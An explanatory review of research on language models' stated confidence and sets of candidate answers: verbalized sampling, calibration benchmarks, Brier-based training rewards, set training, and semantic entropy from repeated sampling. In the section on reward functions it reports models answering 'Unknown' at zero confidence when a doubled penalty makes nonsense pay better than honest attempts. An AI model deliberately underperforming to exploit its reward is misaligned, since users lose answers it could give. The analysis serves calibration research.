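Suppose the starting model writes two equally good programs in a ratio of 60 to 40. If *α* equals *β*, the ratio becomes 69 to 31, and if *α* is nine times *β*, it becomes 98 to 2. The preference acts as a tiebreaker, and its effect grows as the KL penalty weakens.

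Zhang and colleagues argue that a trained model gives the most typical reply to any request. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a typical distribution, which should be close to what it learned from its original text. In creative writing, their prompt, called verbalized sampling, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request. They also measured the diversity of poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 at different stages of training. Under a direct request, diversity fell from 45.4% in the starting model to 10.8% by the stage that trains on human preferences. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30%.

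It is less clear that the probabilities cause the improvement. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for a list scored 2.93 and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, although the probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many right answers. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o reached 89.8% coverage with a plain request for all the answers and 68.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. The underlying account also has limits, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give answers that are more varied than the target data on some datasets.

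Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states and give each a probability. Averaged over ten trials, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities came close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. These probabilities differ in meaning from those in Wang and colleagues' distributions. As Jhang points out, the target in this test is how frequently an answer occurs. Probabilities of being correct should all have been 1, because every state is a correct answer to "name a US state".

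A doctor who used this prompt for the patient with the bloody cough could easily misread the probabilities. Tuberculosis might get 0.40 because medical texts often mention it alongside that symptom, even in a town where the disease has almost disappeared. The tail variant is even less suitable for judging likelihood, because it tells the model to keep every probability below 0.10 whatever the evidence. Verbalized sampling can help a user find candidates, but someone who wants to know how likely each one is should ask separately.

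### How well frontier models do when simply asked

In most tests of the newest models, the model gives only one answer and one confidence level. In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, a quarter were calculations and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

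The researchers compare the results with a Brier score of 0.1875, the score from guessing at random and always stating 25%. Five models did worse. But this baseline is hard to interpret because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right with frequency *a* and states *a* every time scores *a*(1 − *a*), so a model that always states 75% and is right 75% of the time also scores 0.1875. The last column below shows *a*(1 − *a*) for each accuracy.

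| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from stating that accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the random guesser, but its stated confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better by stating 55% every time. The volunteer gained the most from varying the stated confidence, while the two best models matched the volunteer's score partly by answering more questions correctly. The unknowable questions also make the test easier in one way, because a model can learn to recognize them and state 25%.

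Newer models have since replaced these, and their results vary with the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a quiz in which models read values from images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated an average confidence of only 89.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. Gemini had tied for the best Brier score in July, so a good result on one set of questions is weak evidence of how well a model will do on another.

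A useful probability should also change with new evidence. Jhang tested this with 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by adding a sentence that made an everyday conclusion more or less likely. In all 15, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Jhang also had models write five candidate probabilities for the same conclusion, with a weight on each, and took the weighted average. This produced fewer extreme values in every set-up, but in most it also reduced the models' response to the evidence, by up to 13.7 points. The smaller response isn't necessarily an error, because nobody knows how far the probabilities should have moved.

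Models are much less reliable at predicting success on problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after an audit, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% each time. Its probabilities were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70.

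The model made these predictions before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer. It had also picked the conjectures itself, and choosing the problems with the highest estimates tends to select those whose chances it has overestimated. The same can happen when a user reads only the top entry in a hypothesis set. Even if the model's estimates are too low as often as they are too high, the top entry is more likely to be one it has overrated.

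## Rewarding a set of answers during training

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the training, which usually rewards a right answer whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on the stated number. Their model wrote one answer with a confidence *q* and earned

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual reward for correctness and the second is the Brier score. A right answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.64 at 0.4. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 0.9 and only 0.16 at 0.4.

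The obvious worry is that a model could get a perfect Brier score by writing nonsense with a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is correct. That reward is *p*², so the most likely answer earns the most. If tuberculosis has a 0.40 chance of being correct and pneumonia 0.30, stating those confidences earns 0.16 and 0.09 on average, while a nonsense answer given zero confidence earns nothing.

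The proof extends to other proper scoring rules if their penalties are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough. It fails for the logarithmic score, which penalizes a model by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest answer with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − ln 2 on average, or about −0.19, so the model would do better to give a nonsense answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

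Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with zero, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer removed. They trained it separately on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Training set | Test questions | Correctness only: accuracy | ECE | With Brier term: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
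| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 0.49 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, calibration improved greatly and accuracy hardly changed. On unfamiliar questions, calibration error (ECE) roughly halved but remained large. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the instruction to think about doubts. Requiring the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped that analysis.

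Damani and colleagues also sampled the trained model repeatedly and added up its confidences in the different answers it gave to the same question. The totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA, as they should when only one answer can be right, but often went above 1 on unfamiliar questions. The model rated each answer in a separate reply, without seeing the other answers.

### From one answer to a set

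In March 2026 Puri and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, extended this reward to a reply with *K* answers, each with its own confidence:

reward = Σ*cᵢ* − (1/*K*) Σ(*qᵢ* − *cᵢ*)².

The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score over the list. When the list has one answer (*K* = 1), this is the reward Damani and colleagues used. Puri and colleagues also trained a version without confidences, rewarded only for the number of correct answers. On a question with one right answer, that reward is 1 if the answer appears anywhere on the list, so the model is trained directly for pass@*K* within a single reply.

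A reply that repeats an answer earns zero. On questions with one right answer, a reply whose confidences total more than 1 also loses its points for correct formatting. The format has no remainder option like the one Wang, Ma and Liu used, but a model can imply a remainder by giving confidences that total less than 1.

To see what the reward encourages, take one slot on the list. If its answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the slot contributes on average

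*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]/*K*.

Expected values add even when the answers are mutually exclusive, so each slot can be treated separately. A slot's expected reward is again highest when the stated probability *q* equals the true probability *p*. The maximum is *p*(*K* − 1 + *p*)/*K*, which rises with *p*. The best reply therefore lists the *K* most likely answers and gives each its true probability.

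Suppose *K* is 3 and the three most likely answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, leaving 0.2 for answers not on the list. If the model reports these probabilities as its confidences, its expected rewards are 0.417, 0.147 and 0.070, a total of 0.633. A model that treats the list as complete and scales its confidences up to total 1 would report 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The squared differences from the true probabilities are 0.0156, 0.0025 and 0.0006. The model loses a third of their sum, which is about 0.006, or 1% of its expected reward.

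Replacing the third answer with one that has a probability of 0.05 would lower the reward by about 0.036, nearly six times the penalty for inflation. The reward therefore gives a much stronger incentive to find good candidates than to report honest numbers. Dropping the division by *K* would triple the penalty for inflation to 0.019, but an honestly rated answer would then add only *p*² to the reward, so the third answer would add 0.01 instead of 0.07. The designer has to choose whether to strengthen the incentive to find unlikely rivals or to rate them honestly.

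### What the trained models did

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on three kinds of task. The tasks were medical diagnosis, with 25,000 training cases from the DDXPlus dataset; HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs missing; and short programming exercises from MBPP. In the table, "correct" is their score for correct answers per set, and "first" is the accuracy of a single answer, or of the first answer when the model gives a list.

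| Model and request | Diagnosis: correct | First | Missing evidence: correct | First | Coding: correct | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for three | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Single-answer training, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Single-answer training, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Set training | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.35 | 0.49 |
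| Set training with confidences | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.38 | 0.48 |

Training for sets produced more correct answers on every task than asking an existing model for three answers. Puri and colleagues define the score in the "correct" columns as the share of the set that is correct, but for coding it exceeds 1, so there it must be a number of answers. The definition also seems not to fit the questions with missing evidence. Each has one right answer, so at most a third of a list can be correct, and 0.27 is best read as the proportion of lists that contain the answer. The 0.17 for repeated sampling can't be the same measure, because it is lower than the accuracy of one of those samples. The safest comparison on this task is between 0.27 and the scores of the other models that wrote lists, 0.20 and 0.23.

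For diagnosis, the figure of 0.79 fits the other columns better as an average number of correct diagnoses per list than as a share. A share that high would be hard to reconcile with a first answer that is right only 42% of the time, since the model treats its first answer as the likeliest. Under either reading, a model trained to give sets of answers does better than a model trained to give single answers and then asked for a set.

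The accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The list format seems responsible, because the model trained to give single answers also dropped to 0.42 when it had to give three. When the models also reported confidences, accuracy was 0.55 for the model trained to give single answers, 0.32 for the same model when it had to give three, and 0.43 after set training, so set training recovered part of the loss. The total reward is the same wherever the best answer appears in the list, so it doesn't train the model to put that answer first.

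Both effects appear in one test case, the 61-year-old with fever and bloody cough whose accepted list had nine entries. The model trained for single answers chose tuberculosis, which is on the list. The model trained on sets with confidences gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. Pulmonary embolism is not on the list, but the other two are, so the reply earned 2 points minus a Brier penalty of 0.42. Giving pneumonia and tuberculosis a confidence of 1 each would have cut the penalty to 0.07. The rules allow this because the grader accepts several diagnoses and the confidences may total more than 1. The model nevertheless made its three confidences add up to 1, as though only one diagnosis could be right.

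Set training worked most clearly in coding. The first program passed its tests 49% of the time after set training, compared with 29% for a model trained to write one program and 35% for that model when asked for three. Puri and colleagues count two programs as distinct if their syntax trees differ, which is a generous standard. In their example, the task is to compare how many digits two numbers have. The third program made the same comparison as the first and differed only in what it stored in its two variables.

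Set training also reduced the text needed to give several answers. Three diagnoses took 677 tokens in one reply and 1,191 in three separate replies, which repeated much of the same reasoning. For coding, the figures were 235 and 512 tokens. When Puri and colleagues collected 30 diagnoses per patient, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses on average, whereas 30 single-diagnosis replies contained about four.

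### When the numbers add up to one too often

Adding a Brier term for the model's confidences to the reward improved calibration on diagnosis. With set training, it cut the top answer's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.16 to 0.01. Single answers trained with the term had an ECE of 0.02. Pooled over all three diagnoses, the ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.04, although the Brier score hardly changed (0.19 to 0.18). On coding, the top answer's ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.37, which is still poor.

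On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, the top answer's ECE was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 of the model trained with the Brier term on single answers. Puri and colleagues found that the model trained to list several answers strongly tended to make its confidences total 1, even though fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. The confidences in a well-calibrated list would usually total far below 1.

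The small penalty in the earlier example can't fully explain this. Suppose the three answers have true probabilities of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, which matches the average results. Reporting these probabilities would give an expected reward of about 0.19. Scaling them up to 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11 reduces the expected reward by about 0.10, or half. The model had a substantial incentive to lower its numbers but didn't learn to. Puri and colleagues attribute this to exploration, saying the model could have discovered the better totals by trying them during training but did not.

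### Longer lists

Puri and colleagues trained separate models to give two, three, four and five diagnoses, without confidences, and tested them on 5,000 cases. The share of listed diagnoses that were correct fell from 0.78 to 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62. Multiplying each share by the length of the list gives about 1.6, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1 correct diagnoses. (The share for three diagnoses doesn't match the 0.79 in the main results, so these figures are best compared only with one another.)

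Both trends follow from listing the best candidates first. An extra candidate raises the expected number of correct answers if it has any chance of being right, but it lowers the average per entry if it is less likely to be right than the candidates already listed. Here each extra diagnosis added about half a correct answer, less than the two-item list's average of 0.78 per entry.

The developer sets *K* in the prompt, and the model must fill every slot even when it has only one plausible answer. Under the reward with confidences, it can add an absurd answer at zero confidence without losing any reward. The length of the list therefore doesn't indicate how many serious rivals exist, and a reader must rely on the confidences. Puri and colleagues' lists also lack the guarantee of conformal prediction, a related statistical method that varies the size of the set so that it contains the truth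 at a chosen rate.

### How much weight calibration can bear

A small change to the reward can train a model to fail at tasks it could do. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to four billion parameters on a range of rewards, including some that the theory predicts will go wrong. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

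| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with full logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the Brier score as the penalty, the average reward for an honest answer is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. In that case, a model gets a higher reward by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, and Tan and colleagues saw such replies. Accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as expected from the formula. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one collection of mathematics problems but hardly affected it on another. The logarithmic penalty became harmless when the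 researchers cut it to about a fifth of its size.

These results matter more for lists than for single answers. At most one of several competing hypotheses can have a probability above one half, so nearly all of them fall in the range where an overweighted penalty makes nonsense the better choice. If each slot lost twice its Brier score, honest answers with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would earn −0.12 and −0.08 on average. The model would score higher by replacing them with nonsense answers and giving those a probability of zero, which would earn 0. Puri and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it divides the penalty by *K*.

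Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the scoring scheme in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", in which a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. Imagine that the grader draws the threshold *t* at random after the model has stated its confidence *c*, and that lower thresholds are likelier, with density 2(1 − *t*). The model counts as having answered whenever *t* is below *c*. A right answer then earns on average

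∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1 − (1 − *c*)²,

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2*t* d*t* = −*c*².

Damani and colleagues use exactly this reward. Other densities give other rewards that encourage both accuracy and honesty, and the choice of density affects which way a model errs. A reward that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily tends to produce a less overconfident model.

Tan and colleagues prove their results for one answer per question. They credit Shuford, Albert and Massengill with studying several answers per question in 1966, under a rule that gives a constant bonus if any listed option is correct.

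### Models that keep using the same few numbers

Even a well-designed reward can act only on the confidence levels a model produces during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per question from three models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and the models gave wrong answers the same high confidence as right ones. Training with Damani and colleagues' reward left this pattern largely unchanged. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

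As with rare answers under single-answer training, the push towards any confidence value equals its current probability times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question, but states 0.95 confidence 99% of the time and 0.3 the other 1%. Changing from 0.95 to 0.3 would improve its expected Brier score by 0.65², or about 0.42, but the push towards 0.3 is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 25 times as strong.

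Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and assign each reply a new confidence, halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, a right reply gets 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, because otherwise 61% of the examples would have a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. The model learns its confidences from all the examples but its reasoning only from the correct ones. When training on Damani and colleagues' reward followed this stage, the average ECE was 0.086 on mathematics, compared with 0.145 without the stage, and 0.182 on other kinds of question, compared with 0.312. Accuracy rose slightly on both.

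The habit of making confidences total 1 looks like another form of the same problem. A model that almost never writes a list whose confidences total 0.3 has almost no chance to learn that such a list would score better. Supervised examples of incomplete lists might help, although Wang, Luo and colleagues worked only with single answers.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, found a similar collapse when training a model to state one confidence before it starts to reason and another after it has answered. The early confidence should match how often the model solves the question, and the later one should match whether this particular answer is right. When they trained both together, the early confidence shrank to a handful of values and never recovered, because the reward for correctness varied much more from one reply to the next and obscured the signal for the early confidence.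 Training the early confidence on its own first solved this. Puri and colleagues' reward has a similar imbalance, since finding one more correct answer is worth a whole point and a better total may be worth a hundredth.

Finlay and colleagues ran comparisons with a shared training procedure, in which their 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.028 on mathematics, compared with 0.092 for Damani and colleagues' reward. A low ECE alone can be misleading, though. A 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, because it had learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time.

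A more radical remedy is to stop having the model write its confidence as text. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that sampling a number adds noise. If the right confidence is 0.7 and the model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the variance of its reports adds 0.01 to its expected squared error. Training can remove this added error by making the model always write the same number in the same situation, but the models they tested also reused a few numbers across very different situations.

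Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, call them H and L, and reads the confidence from the probabilities the model gives them at a fixed place in the reply:

*c* = *P*(H) / (*P*(H) + *P*(L)).

This number varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so the training procedure can calculate directly how to adjust it, without relying on the model to sample a better value. On mathematics, Fan and colleagues found that CREDO gave 372 usable cut-offs for separating more confident answers from less confident ones, compared with 15 for a model trained on Damani and colleagues' reward. Among the most confident half of the answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with the older reward. The two tokens account for only part of that gain, because CREDO also gives more weight in training to replies whose outcome was surprising, which made the model more accurate.

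They also tried a simpler fix on existing models, replacing the sampled number with the average over all the digits the model might have written. For a model trained only for correctness, this raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 but barely changed the ECE (0.199 to 0.192). The model had information about which answers were better that its written numbers didn't reflect, but it still needed training to turn that information into accurate probabilities. CREDO's confidence is no longer verbalized, so a user sees it only if the developer extracts and displays it, and a list would need a separate reading for each entry.

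### Showing the model several good answers

Developers can also encourage variety without reinforcement learning, by giving the model more than one example response to imitate for each question. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, ask when this is a better use of money than collecting more questions. Their answer depends on how much the training loss varies between questions (*V*ₓ) and between responses to the same question (*V*ᵧ). With *N* questions and *K* responses to each, the variance of the average loss is

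*V*ₓ/*N* + *V*ᵧ/(*NK*).

Extra responses per question shrink only the second term. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, *V*ᵧ was 1.10 times *V*ₓ, so a second response per problem cuts the variance by 26%. On the dialogue set Nectar, the ratio was 0.12, so a second response cuts it by only about 5%. For a fixed budget, the best number of responses per question is the square root of the product of *V*ᵧ/*V*ₓ and the cost of a question divided by the cost of a response. If a question costs ten times as much as a response, the best number is 3.3 for CodeContests and 1.1 for Nectar.

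Amin and colleagues tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B with one and then two randomly chosen responses per question. With two, the loss on unseen responses was 10.1% lower on CodeContests and 1.8% lower on Nectar. On a third dataset, they trained seven models with up to 16 responses per question, and the loss fell each time they increased the number of responses.

The results also depend on how the developer picks the responses. A random selection preserves the mix that the source produces. Keeping only the responses that a reward model rated highest gave the highest reward scores, but the least variety and the worst fit to the unseen responses. A larger pool of candidates doesn't fix this, because it makes it easier to fill every place with the same kind of high-scoring response. If the reward model scores explanations of tuberculosis higher than others, the top four of 64 candidate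 replies may all be about tuberculosis.

It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from variety itself. In a controlled test, a model trained on one response per question had a loss of 1.691. Training on four rewordings of each question lowered the loss to 1.616 when each rewording had a different response, and to 1.630 when the responses were nearly identical. Most of the improvement in that test seems to have come from having more examples.

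Unlike the reward for sets, this kind of training teaches the model to reproduce the range of responses in its examples, including any wrong ones, in the proportions in which they occur. Each reply still contains a single answer without a probability, so a user would have to ask the same question many times to see the alternatives.

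## Finding the alternatives by repeated sampling

A user can also build a hypothesis set by asking a model the same question many times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and treating each group's share of the answers as its probability. This needs no special training and works with any model that answers with some randomness. Suppose a model gives ten replies about the patient who was coughing up blood, and six give tuberculosis, three pneumonia and one bronchitis. The set is then tuberculosis 0.6, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.1.

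Entropy measures how spread out the groups are. Here it is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1)
= 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The maximum for ten replies, reached when they all differ, is ln 10, or 2.30. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by that maximum, which gives 0.39 here, so that results from different numbers of samples are comparable.

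Grouping is difficult when the answers are free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. This test can separate answers that don't conflict. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one reply and to 1 October 1998 in two others, the method counted two groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. It would probably also separate "pneumonia" from "bacterial pneumonia".

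Ten samples also give only rough probabilities. If a model says tuberculosis 60% of the time, the count out of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so five or eight would be unsurprising. An answer with a 10% chance per sample has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in ten samples. The observed shares also sum to one, leaving no probability for answers that haven't come up yet. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, sets this missing probability at the share of samples whose answer occurred only once, which is 0.1 here. It covers only answers the model would eventually give, so it leaves out any disease the model would never name. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) lists other fixes, including one for unseen answers, one for long replies, and one that avoids repeated sampling by estimating the entropy from the model's internal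 activity during a single reply.

### Voting and semantic entropy

Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The correct answer can win the vote even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time, as long as the errors are spread over many different numbers.

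The vote fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose the patient has pneumonia, and the model outputs tuberculosis half the time, pneumonia 30% of the time and bronchitis 20%. A single reply is right 30% of the time. A vote over three replies, with ties broken at random, is right 27.6% of the time, and a vote over hundreds is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting makes small models less accurate on most hard science problems. Neither the level of agreement in a few samples nor the uncertainty in the model's word choices predicted which problems voting would help with. The full list of groups avoids this weakness because pneumonia stays on it, with a share that settles near 30% as the number of samples grows.

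Farquhar and colleagues reduce the whole spread of groups to one number, the semantic entropy. They wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (G12D). Across 30 combinations of model and task, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. An entropy that ignored meaning and used the probabilities of the exact wordings scored 0.691. For long texts, they split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled answers to those questions.

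### When every sample makes the same mistake

Farquhar and colleagues warned that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't catch errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for these errors and 0.88 for errors that varied. The test almost guarantees this low score, because the selected errors all have an entropy of about zero while some correct answers don't. More worryingly, methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on the repeated errors. The AUROC of a probe of the model's internal activity dropped from 0.92 to 0.79.

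As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but errors that repeated across samples did not. Resampling will therefore expose a shrinking share of the errors that remain. Using a different model may help. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of 0.58 with five samples per question. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average than right ones, but the difference was too small to be much use.

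Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's errors more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of thought, so the same model could be compared in both modes. He measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of one kind and two of another, that chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 0.47. On the mathematics set MATH-500, reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's chance of a match from 0.30 to 0.49 and reduced the number of distinct answers across the set from 542 to 334. The chance of a match rose in all ten comparisons between answering with and without reasoning.

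Reasoning also makes a model right more often, so the two modes fail on different problems. When Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, reasoning still made two wrong answers more likely to match in all nine comparisons that had enough data. These matching errors hurt voting less than one might expect, because reasoning cut from 37% to 14% the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right. But they make sampling less useful for finding rival answers, because when a reasoning model is wrong, its other samples are more likely to repeat the error than to suggest an alternative.

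Samples can also agree because of how a question is laid out. Althoubi describes another 2026 study, by Ding, in which the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 after the multiple-choice options were reshuffled. Some samples had apparently agreed because they favored the same position in the list.

### Adding the model's stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence in each sampled answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared this confidence with agreement among samples, testing three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives AUROCs, where "agreement" is the share of samples that gave the most common answer, "stated" is the average confidence of those samples, and "both" is the average of the two.

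| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Both, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two samples scored on both agreement and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than eight samples scored on either signal alone. Agreement is a crude measure with two samples, since they either match or they don't, and stated confidence adds finer distinctions. Contrary to the general pattern, agreement did better than stated confidence on the law questions with two or more samples.

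Althoubi tried seven methods of weighting votes by confidence signals, with eight models and five question sets, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time. So confidence can help a user decide whether to trust the leading answer, even if it rarely helps the system choose a better one. Neither result is much evidence about the rest of the set, and two samples can reveal at most two hypotheses.

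### How often a model says something and how likely it is

Treating a group's share as a probability assumes that a model gives each answer about as often as that answer is likely to be true. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that a good answering model shouldn't do this. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model predicting an unseen toss should always answer heads, for the same reason that always answering tuberculosis earned the highest average reward. A hundred samples from that model would all be heads, although the probability of heads is 0.7.

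The same goes for facts. In another of their examples, one model gives Mark Bils's date of birth as 22 March 1958 without qualification, and a second gives the same date but expresses uncertainty. If neither has a better candidate, both should give that date every time, and only the second model's wording reveals the doubt. A claim's frequency can also be higher than its probability. A model that imitated the American public would say that the Earth is flat in about 10% of its replies, which is no reason to give the claim a 10% chance of being true.

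Wagner and Abend conclude that, of the usual ways to get a probability from a model, only asking for it explicitly is meant to measure the right quantity, although the model may still give a poor answer. They also think many studies have called models badly calibrated after comparing the wrong two numbers.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that how often a model gives each answer can differ greatly from the probabilities it describes. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30, and called it 200 times. It answered A every time, but when asked to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. Across five such targets, the total variation distance from the target (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities) averaged 0.52 for sampling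 and 0.03 for description. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments with a biased coin that found the same gap.

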